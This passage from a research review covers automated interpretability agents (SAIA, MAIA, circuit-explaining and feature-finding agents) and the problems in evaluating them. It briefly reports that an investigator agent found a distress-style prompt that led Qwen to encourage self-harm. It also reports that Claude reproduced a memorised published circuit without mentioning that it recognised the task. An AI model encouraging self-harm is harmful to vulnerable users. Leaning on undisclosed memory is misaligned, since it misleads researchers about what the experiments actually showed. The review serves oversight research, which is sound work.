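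This is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The judge had to choose even when both explanations were equally good, which pulls the result towards 50%. If SAIA were clearly better on a fifth of the models and tied on the rest, it would win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of the choices.

The reported margins of error of two or three points are also probably too small, because GPT-4 judged each pair 10 times. If its judgements of a pair always agreed, there would be only 130 separate comparisons, and the margin would be about eight points. SAIA's explanations are probably closer to the truth than its competitors', but this test is much weaker evidence of that than the predictiveness scores are.

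### Two attributes at once

The researchers also built 10 models that each rely on two attributes. Five give a full score only when both are present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five need only one, so a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach gets a full score. The table shows how many of the planted attributes each agent found.

| Rule and agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
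|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, MAIA-style | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both needed, SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Either enough, MAIA-style | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either enough, SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Self-reflection helped most when the model needed both attributes. If SAIA has found only "wooden", the pictures it expects to score high will include wooden benches away from the beach. SAIA can tell from their low scores that something is missing. The estimate is rough because it comes from only five models, but four successes against none is a large difference.

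When either attribute was enough, SAIA did better on just one model. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one attribute. This is plausible, because pictures with that attribute do score high, but it cannot explain the three models for which SAIA found neither. SAIA had another problem with the bench detector, concluding that it preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Park benches are often wooden, so SAIA had probably picked up a feature that often occurs with the real attribute.

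### Biases that go against expectations

SAIA's explanations were less predictive for models with reversed associations, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women, although they still improved over successive rounds. Li and colleagues think this is partly due to assumptions in the backbone language model, since a model that associates ties with men may be slow to propose the opposite.

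The image generator can cause the same problem. When the prompt was "a person wearing a tie", it almost always produced a man. To measure the effect, the researchers used a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man and controlled how often "a person" in SAIA's prompts was replaced with "a man" or "a woman". SAIA found the bias at every ratio, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly produced men, because there were few pictures of women for comparison.

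SAIA handled more obvious faults fairly well. When the researchers replaced half of its image prompts with blank ones, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. It then ignored the unrelated pictures or tried another approach, such as editing a real photograph. Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, whereas a picture of a man in a tie looks like a correct response to the prompt.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

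Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, two widely used models with no planted biases. They describe YOLOv8 as trained to detect objects for autonomous driving. The score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist" for CLIP, and the detection score for YOLOv8.

SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle. The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute to see whether the same patterns appeared.

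| Model and concept | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but their sizes change a lot on real photographs. They shrink for CLIP, almost to zero for wine glasses, and grow for YOLOv8. This may be partly because real photographs differ in many ways at once. For example, pedestrians away from crosswalks might also be smaller or partly hidden, and either could lower the detection score.

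Whether a model's reliance on a feature is a fault depends on the task, and Li and colleagues leave that judgement to the model's users. A classroom is reasonable evidence that someone is a teacher, since little about a person's appearance would show it. But a driving system also needs to detect pedestrians away from crosswalks, so for that use the YOLOv8 result would justify a controlled follow-up with photographs that differ only in whether a crosswalk is present.

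## An agent for language-model circuits, and where the field is heading

MAIA and SAIA study image models by changing the input. Rott Shaham has since worked on an agent for language models that can also change what happens inside the network. This lets it test whether a component affects the output, which was Huang and colleagues' concern about neuron labels. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), with Rott Shaham among the eight authors, describe the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Much of the paper is about how hard it is to evaluate such an agent.

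### How GPT-2 picks the right name

A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together carry out one task. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finds it. The work is done by attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones:

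1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and register that the name has appeared before. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce a similar signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads look back at the names, favour "Mary" and copy it to the output.

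A sixth group, the negative name movers, pushes against the answer, possibly to limit overconfident mistakes.

The agent doesn't find circuits. It receives a list of a circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and explains what each component does. Its backbone is Claude Opus 4.1, and it has three main tools:

- **Logit lens** translates a component's output into the words it makes more likely.
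- **Activation patching** replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, and measures how the model's prediction changes.
- **Attention patterns** show which earlier words a head draws on.

In each round, Claude reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. In one published run, Claude examined head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover. In the first results, the head attended mostly to the name of the person who wasn't giving anything. When Gregory was the giver, for example, 81% of its attention went to Joseph. Claude considered whether the head responds only to giving, or attends more to names near the start. It tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person.

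Claude concluded that the head identifies the other person as the recipient, which is close to the published role. It also concluded that the head carries information about position rather than particular names, which fits poorly with the published account, in which the head copies a name.

### Grading against published analyses

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with six analyses by human researchers.

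| Task | What the model has to predict | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The person receiving something | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object | The person receiving something | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | The last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
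| Coloured objects | The colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

GPT-5 judged each of the agent's component descriptions by picking the published description that fit it best. This is a multiple-choice test, so a description can earn full credit despite wrong details. Greater-than is especially easy because one group contains only attention heads and the other only MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. Knowing the type of component is enough to choose correctly.

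The team also tested one-shot labelling, in which Claude received tool results for ten prompts, including patching experiments with randomly chosen replacement prompts, and described each component in a single pass. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did only about as well as the one-shot method. Both were competitive with the human analyses but did not consistently match them. The same had happened on FIND's concept modules when GPT-4 started with exemplars.

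Haklay and colleagues argue that grading only the final answer hides an advantage of the agent. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, such as ones that replaced the people with a company and a client, while the one-shot method could not revise its first idea. This is a fair description of the process, but better experiments should eventually lead to better explanations. Testing whether each explanation predicts a component's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts could show whether the agent's experiments do so.

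### When the published answer is doubtful

Some disagreements with the published analyses may not be the agent's mistakes. Researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent did not find this pattern consistently. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

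They also questioned part of the entity-tracking analysis from the fine-tuning paper that Rott Shaham co-wrote with Prakash and Bau. That paper labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the queried box and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases.

A patching test gives less reason to doubt the label. If a head were working against the correct answer, replacing its output should often make that answer more likely, but this happened in at most 18% of cases for any head. The label may describe the heads' combined effect reasonably well but be wrong for some of them.

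### Memorization and the noise test

Claude may also have known some of the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. The part of its answer printed in the paper correctly places all 16 heads from five of the six groups, but also puts two wrong heads among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too.

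It was easy to miss that Claude had memorised the published answer, because it didn't mention recognising the task during its analysis, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. On entity tracking, Claude did not recall the published findings but could still guess a similar mechanism from one example. Matching a published analysis is therefore weak evidence that an agent discovered anything through its experiments.

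To find out whether Claude was using its results at all, the team corrupted them:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 they are completely shuffled. For the logit lens, shuffling assigns the probabilities to the wrong words. Both methods' accuracy on the indirect-object circuit changed little up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially.

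The fall rules out the simplest explanation, that Claude ignored the experiments and recited the paper. Memory may still have helped when the results were clean. The prompt told Claude to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might follow badly corrupted data even if it knew the right answer. The flat stretch is also ambiguous. Claude could have filled gaps in the noisy data from memory, or it could have recovered the true pattern by comparing several prompts, since only the real signal repeats across them.

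### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's output. Each head has two sets of weights: KQ weights determine which words it looks at, and OV weights determine what information it copies from them. The researchers swap each set separately and calculate the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂:

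dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the model's next-word predictions before and after a swap, across 40 examples.

The team then used the silhouette score to measure how well each method had grouped the heads. For each head, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the head's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores close to 1 indicate tight, separate groups. A negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

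| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

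Both automated methods beat random grouping on every task, and the experts usually beat both by this measure. The agent's small lead over one-shot labelling on the first task is well within the variation between runs. Since the best runs sometimes equal or exceed the experts, the score could help researchers choose among several runs without a human answer to compare them with.

The measure evaluates only how the agent groups the heads, not how it describes them, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and explain them all wrongly. Swapping two heads in different layers could also make them look unrelated when they do the same job on differently encoded information. On the Pythia circuit, the score was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the experts. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

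### Tests with known circuits and features

Another way to avoid memorization is to build models whose circuits no one has published. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark has 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, with 163 labelled components. They left out the indirect-object tasks, citing the memorization findings.

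Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes what it does, tests the proposal by intervening on the component, and then assigns it one of five labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, HyVE chose the right label 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it correctly identified the whole model's task in 83% of cases. Its written descriptions of components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

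With the stronger backbones, HyVE usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed when testing them, because its plans were incomplete or its code didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two components. On a real arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, Claude explained eight of ten components correctly.

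Other agents study features, which are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) compared an agent's refined explanations with one-shot labels. A refined explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the backbone model.

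This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared a single one-shot label with up to four of the agent's refinements. If all five explanations were equally good, a refinement would still rank first 80% of the time. They also ranked the explanations with the same metrics that guided the refinement.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on a different problem. Given a concept such as Portuguese text, an agent had to find the best matching feature among 131,072. The top agent, using Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond selectively to a concept. They did much worse than the experts at finding features that push the model's writing towards it, where the best agent score was 31.5 and the experts' was 57.8.

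Some of the expert features came from public collections chosen for steering models, which may explain part of that gap. But Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake on FIND's numeric functions in 2023.

### What Rott Shaham and her co-authors want from these agents

Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL in 2024 that the goal was "to create an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". She has been more cautious about what such a researcher could achieve, telling the Weizmann Institute that "the goal isn't to claim complete understanding". She wants to make the study of neural networks more systematic, rigorous and scalable, and thinks the approach might help people find failures and hidden biases before they deploy a model.

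She also wants to use these methods in other sciences. One plan is to have an agent design images for experiments on human perception, a task researchers usually do by hand, and compare people's responses with those of artificial systems. She sees a shared problem in the study of brains and neural networks, since both are complex systems that learn from data. The abstract of her Technion talk, *Understanding and Enhancing Deep Neural Networks with Automated Interpretability*, lists automating scientific discovery as a future direction.

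In their 2024 paper, Rott Shaham and her colleagues described MAIA as a supplement to human oversight, not a replacement. People still need to catch its mistakes, and the paper's warning about the bias search, that finding no fault does not prove a model has none, applies generally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that human experts check a random sample of an agent's explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks had flagged.

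Schwettmann, who co-led MAIA, now works at the AI research organisation Transluce. MAIA relied on a general model, but in a 2025 talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, she argued for training specialised oversight agents on large amounts of safety-relevant data.

She also argued that checks should continue after deployment, to measure how close a system is to failing. Transluce trains "investigator agents" to find situations that produce a given behaviour. One found a prompt, written as if by a user in distress, that led the model Qwen to encourage self-harm. Such an agent can find a rare failure without explaining any of the model's components.

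### Do agents need to look inside?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this focus on behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested which prompt changes affected them. In one case, a model misstated a function's range, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so.

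The researchers then asked other agents to judge claims about such changes. Each claim in *Would this change your answer?* states that an edit shifts the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

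Barez and colleagues cite this result in their survey when they conclude that current internal tools give interpretability agents no clear gain. One example they name is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current versions make things up and give vague answers. The oracles may also just recover the text the other model was reading, which would be of little use to an agent that already has the transcript.

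The result is narrower than the survey's wording suggests. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well agents predict the effects of changing a prompt, and agents can often work out those effects from the text. The researchers did not test whether tools for inspecting a model's internals help an agent explain a circuit or find the component responsible for a fault.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about studying the inside of neural networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable, so researchers can study them directly instead of first extracting features with a second network. The essay calls for experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations of neurons and circuits.

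Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, and another 7% had two related functions. Many apparent mixtures of functions seem to develop from a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

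If this is right, the neuron is a sensible unit for agents like MAIA to study. But Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A stricter test would check the labels across each neuron's full range of activity, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with MAIA's labels for image networks.
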